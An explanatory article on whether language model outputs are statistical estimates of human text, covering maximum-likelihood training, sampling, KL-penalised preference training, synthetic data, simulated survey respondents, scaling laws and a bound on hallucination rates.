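# Are Language Model Outputs Statistical Estimates Drawn from Human Data?

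## What does it mean to call a language model's output a statistical estimate?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which compute those probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers fit the parameters to trillions of words of text, most of it written by people. The models' outputs are therefore often described as statistical estimates based on patterns in human data, in contrast to facts that a person might know directly or a database might store. Engineers, philosophers and critics all use this "estimation description", but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

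The idea of predicting text one piece at a time is older than the software that does it. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter and corrected each wrong guess, to measure how much information English carries. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term "language model" between 1975 and 1985 for programs that predicted words by counting them. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes training a modern model as Shannon's guessing game played by a machine.

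### From text to probabilities

Before the model processes a text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of one, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Common English words are mostly single tokens. Other words are split, and not always where a linguist would split them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's tokeniser treated 940 as one token but split 941 into "9" and "41", which helps to explain why older models did badly at arithmetic on long numbers.

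The network replaces each token number with a list of numbers (for example, 768 or 1,024), passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which makes the results positive and makes them sum to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax converts them to 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

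To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the next distribution might give "the" a probability of 0.77. The software repeats these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a well-fitted model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the context, it gives "Darwin" a high probability too.

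### The estimand, the estimator and the estimate

In statistics, the estimand is the unknown quantity someone wants to know, the estimator is the procedure for approximating it from data, and the estimate is the value the procedure returns. For example, a pollster's estimand might be the share of all voters who back a candidate. The estimator is then the procedure of calculating that share in a random sample, and the estimate is the result, such as 43%.

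Suppose that a small corpus contains the words "The sky is" ten times, followed by "blue" seven times, "grey" twice and "falling" once. The estimand is the probability of each next word in whatever larger body of writing the corpus came from. The simplest estimator divides the number of times the word follows the context by the number of times the context occurs, which gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These estimates could easily be wrong. If "blue" followed half the time in the larger body of writing, a sample of ten would still contain seven or more blues about 17% of the time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of their textbook, give a similar warning about a word that occurs 400 times in a million. The estimate of 0.0004 is the value that makes that corpus most probable, but it may be a poor guide to a different one.

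Developers of neural models do not divide counts. They minimise log loss, also known as cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3 (with natural logarithms), and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For the ten sky sentences, a model that gives probabilities *b*, *g* and *f* to "blue", "grey" and "falling" has an average loss of −(0.7 ln *b* + 0.2 ln *g* + 0.1 ln *f*). Four candidates compare as follows:

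| Blue | Grey | Falling | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.972 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.829 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.802 |

No other choice of probabilities gives a lower loss than the last row. Moving a tiny amount of probability, ε, from "blue" to "grey" changes the loss by about ε × (0.7/*b* − 0.2/*g*). At the minimum, no such move in either direction can lower the loss, so 0.7/*b* must equal 0.2/*g*, and by the same reasoning both must equal 0.1/*f*. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts. Since they sum to one, minimising log loss gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same probabilities that counting gave.

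Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The probability of the ten observed continuations is *b*⁷ × *g*² × *f*, and minus its logarithm is ten times the average loss, so the same values minimise the loss and maximise the likelihood. The ten continuations are about 19 times as probable under the last row of the table as under the first. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes the training objective of modern language models as maximum likelihood, implemented by minimising cross-entropy.

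The result generalises beyond the example about the sky. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a study of recommendation systems built like language models, proves that the loss-minimising probabilities for any context that occurs at least once equal the frequencies observed after that context. A real network may not match these frequencies exactly. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) shows that the loss reaches its theoretical lower bound only if the model matches the observed frequencies in every context. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so if some tokens never follow a context, a model with finite parameters can only approach that bound.

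A model can also match its corpus without matching the estimand, which is the true distribution of text. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that the best possible model, scored on the true distribution rather than on a sample from it, would reproduce that distribution exactly. It adds that we cannot expect this in practice, because data are finite, optimisation is imperfect and a given network cannot express every distribution. Nobody can check a model directly against the true distribution either. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes that distribution as unknown and complex for any natural language, and as something to approximate from finite data.

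### Why counting is not enough

Han and colleagues' condition that the context must occur at least once rules out most of the contexts that matter, because long contexts are nearly always new. If "The sky over Walden Pond this morning is" never appears in the corpus, the counting estimator divides zero by zero and gives no estimate. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences, because people keep inventing new ones. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, including punctuation, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, almost none of which occur in the works. A counting model built on Shakespeare has only six possible continuations after "It cannot be", and one of its randomly generated sentences contains a run of words directly from *King John*.

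Before neural networks took over, researchers modified the counting method in two ways. An n-gram model (an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens) uses only the last few words of the context, so it estimates the probability of "blue" after a whole sentence about Walden Pond from how often "blue" follows "so beautifully". Smoothing moves some probability from sequences that occur in the corpus to sequences that do not. The crudest version adds one to every count. In a corpus of restaurant queries, this drastically cuts the probability of "to" after "want", from 0.66 to 0.26. Add-one smoothing also returns an estimate for a context that never occurs, but the estimate is useless because every word in the vocabulary gets the same probability, making "refrigerator" as likely as "blue".

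A parametric model avoids the division. It is a formula with a fixed set of adjustable numbers that returns a distribution for any context that fits in its input. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters fitted to more than 15 trillion tokens, far too few parameters to store separate probabilities for every context. All contexts share the parameters, so an adjustment that lowers the loss on one sentence also shifts the probabilities after many others. This sharing lets the model produce a distribution for a sentence nobody has written before, but how good that distribution is depends on more than the data.

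The field's notation treats a language model's distribution as an estimate. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes an unknown distribution over sequences of tokens and writes the model's version with a hat, the usual statistical mark for an estimated quantity. So the estimand is the unknown distribution over text, the estimator is the whole training procedure, and the estimate is the distribution that the fitted model returns.

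### The distribution and the draw

A user, however, reads a string of tokens, and the software usually picks each token at random. In effect, it divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, then generates a random number and prints the token whose segment the number lands in. With the sky estimates above, it prints "grey" in about one run out of five. The probabilities are the same in every run, and "grey" is a random result, like a six rolled on a die, rather than an estimate. "Output" can refer to either the next-token distribution, which may be an estimate, or the text, which is drawn from that distribution.

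The usual sampling settings widen the gap. Before applying softmax, the software can divide the scores by a number called the temperature. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 gives the four words nearly equal probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. The network's scores are the same at every temperature. The text comes from the distribution that training produced only when the temperature is 1. Other temperatures change that distribution, and the result has not been fitted to any data.

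At the lowest temperature setting, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same context always yields the same text. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by an estimate, a single best guess, although choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable sentence. Developers of chat systems tend to avoid this setting because it makes the prose generic and repetitive. Plain random sampling can produce strange sentences, because there are so many improbable tokens that the software picks one fairly often. Most systems use a method between these two.

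### Pretraining and post-training

The mathematics above describes pretraining. Developers start with random parameters, so the first predictions are no better than chance, and feed the network text from web crawls, books, encyclopedias and computer code. At each position, the training program computes the log loss on the true next token, then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the average loss, a method known as gradient descent. The model always predicts from the real preceding text rather than its own earlier guesses. No one has to label the data, because the document already contains the correct next token. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. In early work with OpenAI's GPT models, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old drew the continuation "Explain the theory of gravity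 to a 6 year old," which is a reasonable prediction if the request is part of a list of similar ones.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three steps. Instruction tuning uses the same log loss as before, but on a chosen collection of instructions and good responses, and computes it only on the responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less so. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems that a program can check, such as sums, and rewards correct attempts. These steps change the purpose of the probabilities. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the distribution over how a text continues, which is an estimation problem, from the distribution over what a system should reply.

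### Three claims in one description

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a well-known version of the view that a model's output is a statistical estimate. He describes language models as "generative mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens" in public human text. On this description, someone who asks a model who the first person on the Moon was is really asking which words are most likely to follow that question in the corpus. Direct knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that someone holds first-hand, through observation, lookup or their own derivation, and has not inferred from what others have written. Shanahan observes that people can check with their own eyes and ears, consult a reference work or think the matter through. The contrast is less clear than it was in 2022, because developers now routinely connect models to search engines and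 calculators.

Someone who calls a language model's output a statistical estimate may be making any of three claims. The weakest, the claim about training, is that developers fitted the model to data by a statistical method. This is true of pretraining, which fits the model by maximum likelihood. Everyone in the debate can accept this claim and still disagree about the other two.

The claim about tracing goes further, holding that identifiable patterns or documents in the training data explain each output. This is trivially true of the counting estimator, whose 0.7 can be traced to the ten sentences. A network that uses the same parameters for every context doesn't come with a list of sources for each output, so the claim about training does not settle whether its outputs can be traced. Millière and Buckner discuss an extreme case called "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block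 imagined in 1981, which converses perfectly by looking up answers its builders wrote in advance. Neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples, and some of GPT-4's replies may be near copies of its training text. Millière and Buckner treat lookup as the hypothesis to rule out, and argue that models do more than this by blending patterns into new text.

The strongest claim is that, because outputs are estimates, models cannot reason, know things or go beyond the data. Shanahan defends a careful version of one part of this claim. He argues that a bare model does not "really" know anything because, at bottom, all it does is predict sequences, but he does not rule out that such words could apply to some system built on a language model. Millière and Buckner call the general inference from "it only predicts tokens" to "so it cannot think" the Redescription Fallacy. A piano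 is only hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. Anyone making this kind of inference needs separate evidence that a system fitting the description lacks the ability in question. This is a good reply to the inference, but it leaves the conclusion open, since showing that token prediction does not rule out reasoning does not show that a given model reasons. To show that, Millière and Buckner want evidence from inside trained models as well as from their behaviour.

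The claim about limits could also be true even if the claim about tracing is false. Tracing every output to a handful of documents would strongly support the claim about limits, but an output that blends a million documents may fall short of reasoning just as a copy of one does.

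## What is being estimated, before and after post-training?

During pretraining, a model estimates the distribution of text from which its corpus was drawn. Users usually want to know what happened, how likely something is, or what to do, and the right probabilities for those questions can differ from word frequencies. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish three distributions that a model's probabilities might approximate. The completion distribution describes how a text continues, the event distribution describes what happens in the world, and the response distribution describes how a system should reply to a query. They argue that researchers often measure one of these, compare it with another, and then blame the model for the difference.

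### One coin, three probabilities

Wagner and Abend's main example is a coin that lands heads more than half the time. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and 100 tosses give 60 heads and 40 tails. Observers report every head but only half of the tails, so the corpus contains 60 reports of heads and 20 of tails. A base model that matched this corpus exactly would give "heads" a probability of 0.75 after "The coin landed on", although the coin's probability of landing heads is still 0.6. If a user asks for a guess about the next toss and only wants the guess to be right, the best reply is "heads" every time, which means giving "heads" a probability of 1.

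| What the probability describes | Probability of heads | Correct guesses when software samples from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the corpus | 0.75 | 55% |
| Tosses of the coin | 0.60 | 52% |
| Best reply to "Guess the next toss" | 1.00 | 60% |

The event distribution is the only one that accurately describes the coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, but sampling from it gives the worst guesses. Software that prints "heads" 60% of the time is right when the guess and the coin are both heads (0.6 × 0.6) or both tails (0.4 × 0.4), which comes to 52%. Always answering "heads" is right 60% of the time. A model that does this may not be overestimating the chance of heads, because its probability of 1 reflects which guess is best, not how often the coin lands heads.

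The distribution of completions matches the distribution of events if writers see the outcome and always report it faithfully, but real writers leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also cite a finding that models favour heads even when the prompt specifies a fair coin.

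The wording of the prompt matters too. If a text makes clear that the speaker has not seen the toss and has to guess, a rational speaker who knows the bias will say "heads" every time. A corpus full of such speakers would lead even a base model to give "heads" a probability of 1. For the same reason, Wagner and Abend object to experiments that treat a plain continuation and a question about that continuation as equivalent. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" roughly the probability that it has in text. When the prompt asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should name the most frequent word nearly every time, so a gap between the two probabilities is not evidence of a fault.

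People are less consistent than this argument assumes. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that humans add randomness to their choices even when trying to predict. They also concede that their starting point, a single persistent distribution behind all language, is probably an oversimplification.

A user can also ask for the event distribution directly by having the model write a percentage. If the model writes "60%", that figure is separate from the probability the network gives to the token "60". Wagner and Abend think that, of the common ways to use a model, only these explicit reports are meant to estimate the probabilities of events, though the reports may not be accurate.

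### The Moon and the Shire

Shanahan interprets the question about the Moon as really asking which words are likely to come next, and this interpretation applies equally to fiction. In his examples, a model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Armstrong was a real person and Frodo is a character in Tolkien's novels, but Shanahan argues that this difference does not appear in what the model does.

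The completion distribution for the Moon question also carries information about the landing itself, because people wrote "Neil Armstrong" as a result of Armstrong getting there first. If Buzz Aldrin had climbed down the ladder before him, journalists and historians would have written Aldrin's name, and the most likely continuation would have changed with it. The only facts about Frodo are what Tolkien wrote, so the corpus is the right place to look for an answer about him. In both cases, the question about the corpus has the same answer as the question the user meant.

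A good estimate of what people would say can be a bad answer when many people are wrong. Wagner and Abend use a 2022 survey of American adults to imagine a model that, when asked whether the Earth is flat or round, answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "I'm not sure" 10%. This is a good estimate of what Americans would say but a terrible service to users, because about one in ten would be told, perhaps in a completely confident tone, that the Earth is flat. Minimising log loss favours the common answer over the true one wherever they differ. Developers need a better-chosen prompt or further training to get a different answer reliably.

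### What preference training maximises

The best-known form of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. The reward model gives any text a score, called the reward, and developers then train the language model to produce texts with higher rewards.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if reward is the whole objective, the best a model can do is put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or on the few texts that tie for it. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they list translation, summarisation and story generation among the tasks where researchers have seen text degenerate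 in this way.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, here a base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each text, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its base probability, then average these logarithms over the texts that the new model produces. Write *p*₀(*x*) for the base probability of a text *x*, *p*(*x*) for its new probability, *r*(*x*) for its reward and β for the weight of the penalty. The training program tries to maximise

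Σ *p*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − β Σ *p*(*x*) ln[*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

and the distribution that does so is

*q*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

The proof is short, and an appendix to *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out. Taking logarithms of the second formula and rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β ln[*q*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)] + β ln *Z*. Put this in place of *r*(*x*) in the objective. The terms in *p*₀ cancel, leaving

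β ln *Z* − β Σ *p*(*x*) ln[*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

The sum is the KL divergence of *p* from *q*, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since β ln *Z* doesn't depend on *p*, the objective is highest when *p* equals *q*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible continuations, A with a base probability of 0.9 and B with 0.1. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.25. Multiplying each base probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46 for B. Dividing by their total, 6.36, gives new probabilities of 0.14 for A and 0.86 for B. The table compares this solution with some alternatives.

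| Probability of B | Expected reward | Penalty (β × KL) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (base model) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 (collapse) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Moving the last 14 points of probability to B would add 0.14 to the expected reward and about 0.18 to the penalty.

A real training run only approximates this solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The formula is a good guide to the direction in which preference training pushes the probabilities, but it predicts their exact values poorly.

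### Is 0.86 an estimate of anything?

The probability that the post-trained model gives B depends on the base model, the rewards, and β, which the developers choose. If the base model gives B a probability of 0.1 and B's reward is 1 higher than A's, a β of 1 raises B's probability to 0.23, and a β of 0.1 raises it to more than 0.999. The two results differ only because of β, since no new information about people has been added. Neither result estimates the frequency of B in human text, which the base model put at 0.1, or the share of raters who prefer B, which is about 73% under the Bradley–Terry formula that developers usually use to relate rewards to preferences.

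Korbak and colleagues nevertheless offer an interpretation under which 0.86 is the result of inference. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how strongly the evidence supports that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The formula for *q* has the same form, with the base model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence. B's odds start at 1 to 9, and the evidence multiplies them by about 55, giving odds of about 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86.

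Filtering the base model's output has the same effect. Suppose we generate 1,000 continuations from the base model, keep every B, and keep each A with a probability of 1/54.6, or 1.8%. About 100 Bs and 16 As would remain, so B would make up 86% of them. On this reading, 0.86 is the share of B among the base model outputs that would pass a quality check.

Shanahan makes a similar argument in plainer terms. He imagines a base model completing "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is a controversial politician. The model might produce a compliment or a crude insult with equal probability. If raters are told to favour neutral replies, the fine-tuned model might continue with "a well-known politician". Shanahan says that the user is still asking which words are likely to come next, but now among the words that users and raters would approve of. He regards the result as a "slightly skewed" model of human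 language, equivalent to a base model whose corpus includes extra texts by raters and users. In the example with A and B, the skew is much larger. For every ten texts in the original corpus, the raters would have to add about 54 that end in B, so most of the enlarged corpus would be texts that nobody ever wrote.

The Bayesian reading is mathematically exact, but it uses the word "evidence" loosely. A hospital can measure how much more often a test is positive in sick patients than in healthy ones, whereas the factor of 55 comes from a reward score and a setting. It seems more accurate to say that 0.86 combines two estimates, one of how people write and one of what raters prefer, with a decision about how much weight to give each.

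A reward model can be trained to estimate what raters prefer, but raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues report that raters agreed with one another 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another, and they doubt that there is a single true preference for a reward model to learn. When a program checks the answers instead, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward is not based on human preferences.

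### How human are the data?

The phrase "human data" is also becoming less accurate. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use for training data. They found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of the pages. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, warns that only 10% to 15% of pages state a publication date and that these are not a random subset. False positives probably explain little of the 10%, since the software flagged only about 1% of .com pages from January 2021.

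The AI-written share is higher when only articles are counted. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Graphite in which articles written mainly by AI reached 48% of new English-language articles within two years of ChatGPT's release. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025. These figures describe the web, not any training set, because developers filter what they collect.

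Developers also add model-written text on purpose because, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the supply of good human text no longer keeps pace with the computing power available to train on it. The developers of the model Trinity Large drew on a mix of 20 trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI, the company that handled the data, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. A rephrased page keeps much of what a person wrote, but its word frequencies come partly from the model that reworded it.

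*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion. The developers chose the mixture of sources based on the benchmark scores they predicted it would produce. Unlike a pollster, whose population exists before the poll, they partly made their own population and adjusted it to get a better model. Training on this mixture is still estimation in the sense of the claim about training, since the model learns by minimising log loss. But the estimand is a designed mixture of human and model writing, which is hard to call a body of human text.

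*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by using an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus, which its developers generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. When asked about entities outside those articles, one of the models trained on it declined to answer in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. People seldom write web pages to say that they don't know something, so the higher rate probably owes more to the corpus's designers than to the habits of human writers, although the facts in the corpus still come from Wikipedia's editors.

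### Predicting what people will answer

Language model outputs literally serve as statistical estimates in one application. Researchers describe a person to a model, add a survey question, and use the replies to estimate how real people would answer. The estimand is the distribution of answers in a real population, and researchers can check the estimate with a survey.

Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, discusses a large test of this idea, published in *Nature* and led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical participants and the experimental messages and questions, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect. The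 predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants.

The correlations stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so copying the results can't explain those predictions. A second archive of 15 very large studies gave lower correlations, though they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. These findings fit the description of outputs as estimates, because people have written a great deal about how they react to messages and arguments, and a model can extrapolate from that writing to an experiment that no document reports.

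The estimates also have systematic errors. Bickley points out that GPT-4 often ranked treatments well but estimated their effects at around twice their real size. It was also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

Developers can train models directly to predict human answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's. Post-training can therefore make a model a better estimator of people, although training for helpful replies has a different target.

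Models without such training tend to vary less than the people they simulate, which *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls "variance collapse". *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated answers came close to survey averages, but the links between answers and personal characteristics often differed from the real ones, sometimes in sign. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reviews a study in which GPT-3.5 exaggerated partisan and racial hostility about sevenfold, and another in which models shifted towards socially desirable answers. Simulating individuals is harder still. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins" of particular people failed to replicate their views. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in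 *This human study did not involve human subjects*, say that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behaviour.

Some of the narrowness depends on which of the model's numbers researchers use. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) obtained two answer distributions from each of three models for questions in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. One was the next-token probabilities of the answer letters, and the other was percentages that the model wrote out. On a scale where higher numbers mean more evenly spread answers, real people averaged 0.77. The written percentages scored 0.83 to 0.87, slightly too even, and the token probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51. When the prompt asked for the opinion of a specific group, the two distributions had different top answers on 37% of questions. Some gap is expected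 under Wagner and Abend's distinction, because asking for one answer calls for the best reply, while asking for percentages calls for an estimate of the population.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a close match can be misleading. They ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the percentages one model wrote, without telling the model to imitate any of them. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents had spread their answers almost evenly across the options, so a nearly even guess was bound to score well.

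## What does estimation theory predict about a model's errors and confidence?

If a base model's probabilities are estimates, statistical theory should predict how large their errors are, which questions produce them, and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The theory predicts all three fairly well for base models, which is the best evidence that the probabilities are literally estimates. It predicts less about post-trained models, though it explains some of the ways they differ from base models.

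### How loss falls with size and data

A statistical model can miss the truth because it is too simple to match it, or because its sample is too small. Some error would remain even without these faults, since nobody can predict everything a writer will do. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, applied this classical division to language models. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and fitted a formula to the final log losses:

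loss = entropy + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The entropy term and the other four letters are constants chosen to fit the results. Entropy is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the text itself is unpredictable. For the ten sentences about the sky, this minimum was an average loss of 0.802. The term in *N* is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term in *D* is the loss added by limited training. If α were 1/3, developers would need eight times as many parameters to halve the *N* term, and the extra parameters would not reduce the *D* term.

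In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues attributed these problems to fitting software that stopped too early and to rounding in the published figures. Their refit agreed with the other two methods in the original work.

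*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits Hoffmann and colleagues' runs well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted and predicted runs grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula that had lower errors in most tests. In one set of runs, it cut the error by about two-thirds on models larger than those used for fitting.

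The entropy term also depends on which formula is fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models of computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula put the entropy term well above zero, while a rival formula put it close to zero. The paper argues that the lower figure makes sense for a finite corpus, because almost every run of 4,095 tokens occurs only once and so has a single continuation, which leaves no uncertainty. But the estimand is the distribution the corpus was drawn from, where a long context can still have several possible continuations. It therefore seems safest to treat the entropy term as a fitted constant, not as a measurement of how unpredictable English is.

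Average loss is also a poor measure of truthfulness, because it measures an unexpected comma and an invented court case in the same units. Predicting how often a model will invent court cases requires a different piece of theory.

### Why a good estimator makes false statements

Researchers call a model's plausible false statements hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum hallucination rate by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that writes only valid statements has in effect learned to tell them from invalid ones, so the writing must be hard if the judging is hard.

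They divide all plausible strings into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and generously assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in *E*. For the judging task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", half of the test strings come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The language model itself acts as the judge. A string passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of wrong verdicts, then

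err ≥ 2 errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. δ is a cruder measure. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the strings that pass as valid and the total probability of those strings in the training distribution.

The proof starts from the test's even mixture, which makes 2 errᵢᵢᵥ equal to the training probability of the valid strings that fail plus the share of errors that pass. Each error that passes has a model probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors that pass is at most their total model probability. The training probability of the strings that fail is at most δ more than the model's probability for them. That model probability is split between errors and valid strings, and the valid strings have at most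 1/|*E*| each, or |*V*|/|*E*| in total. The errors that pass and the errors that fail together have model probability err, so 2 errᵢᵢᵥ is at most err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

Suppose a corpus never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. It gets half of the test wrong, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 0.5. No date passes, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

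The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that log loss makes it small. If we multiply the probability of every passing string by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 equals the model's total for those strings minus their true total. Unless that difference is zero, a slightly different *s* would lower the loss. This is the same reasoning that determined the probabilities of "blue" and "grey", applied to a very large group of strings. A large network should easily learn such a simple adjustment.

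A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows when δ is large. If people who discuss birthdays in the corpus nearly always give a date, the model puts all its probability on a reply that rarely occurs there, so its δ is close to 1 and the minimum error rate drops to zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and declines everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a very poor estimate of how people write. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

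### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

The birthday example involved one person whom the corpus never mentioned. To predict an overall error rate, we need to know how many such people there are, but we can't count them from the corpus because they aren't in it. Alan Turing found a way to estimate what is missing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. His method estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new as the share of past observations that were of things seen exactly once.

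To see why this works, suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. If we set each statement aside in turn, its subject is missing from the other nine in two of the ten cases. The chance that another statement drawn from the same source concerns someone new is therefore about 20%.

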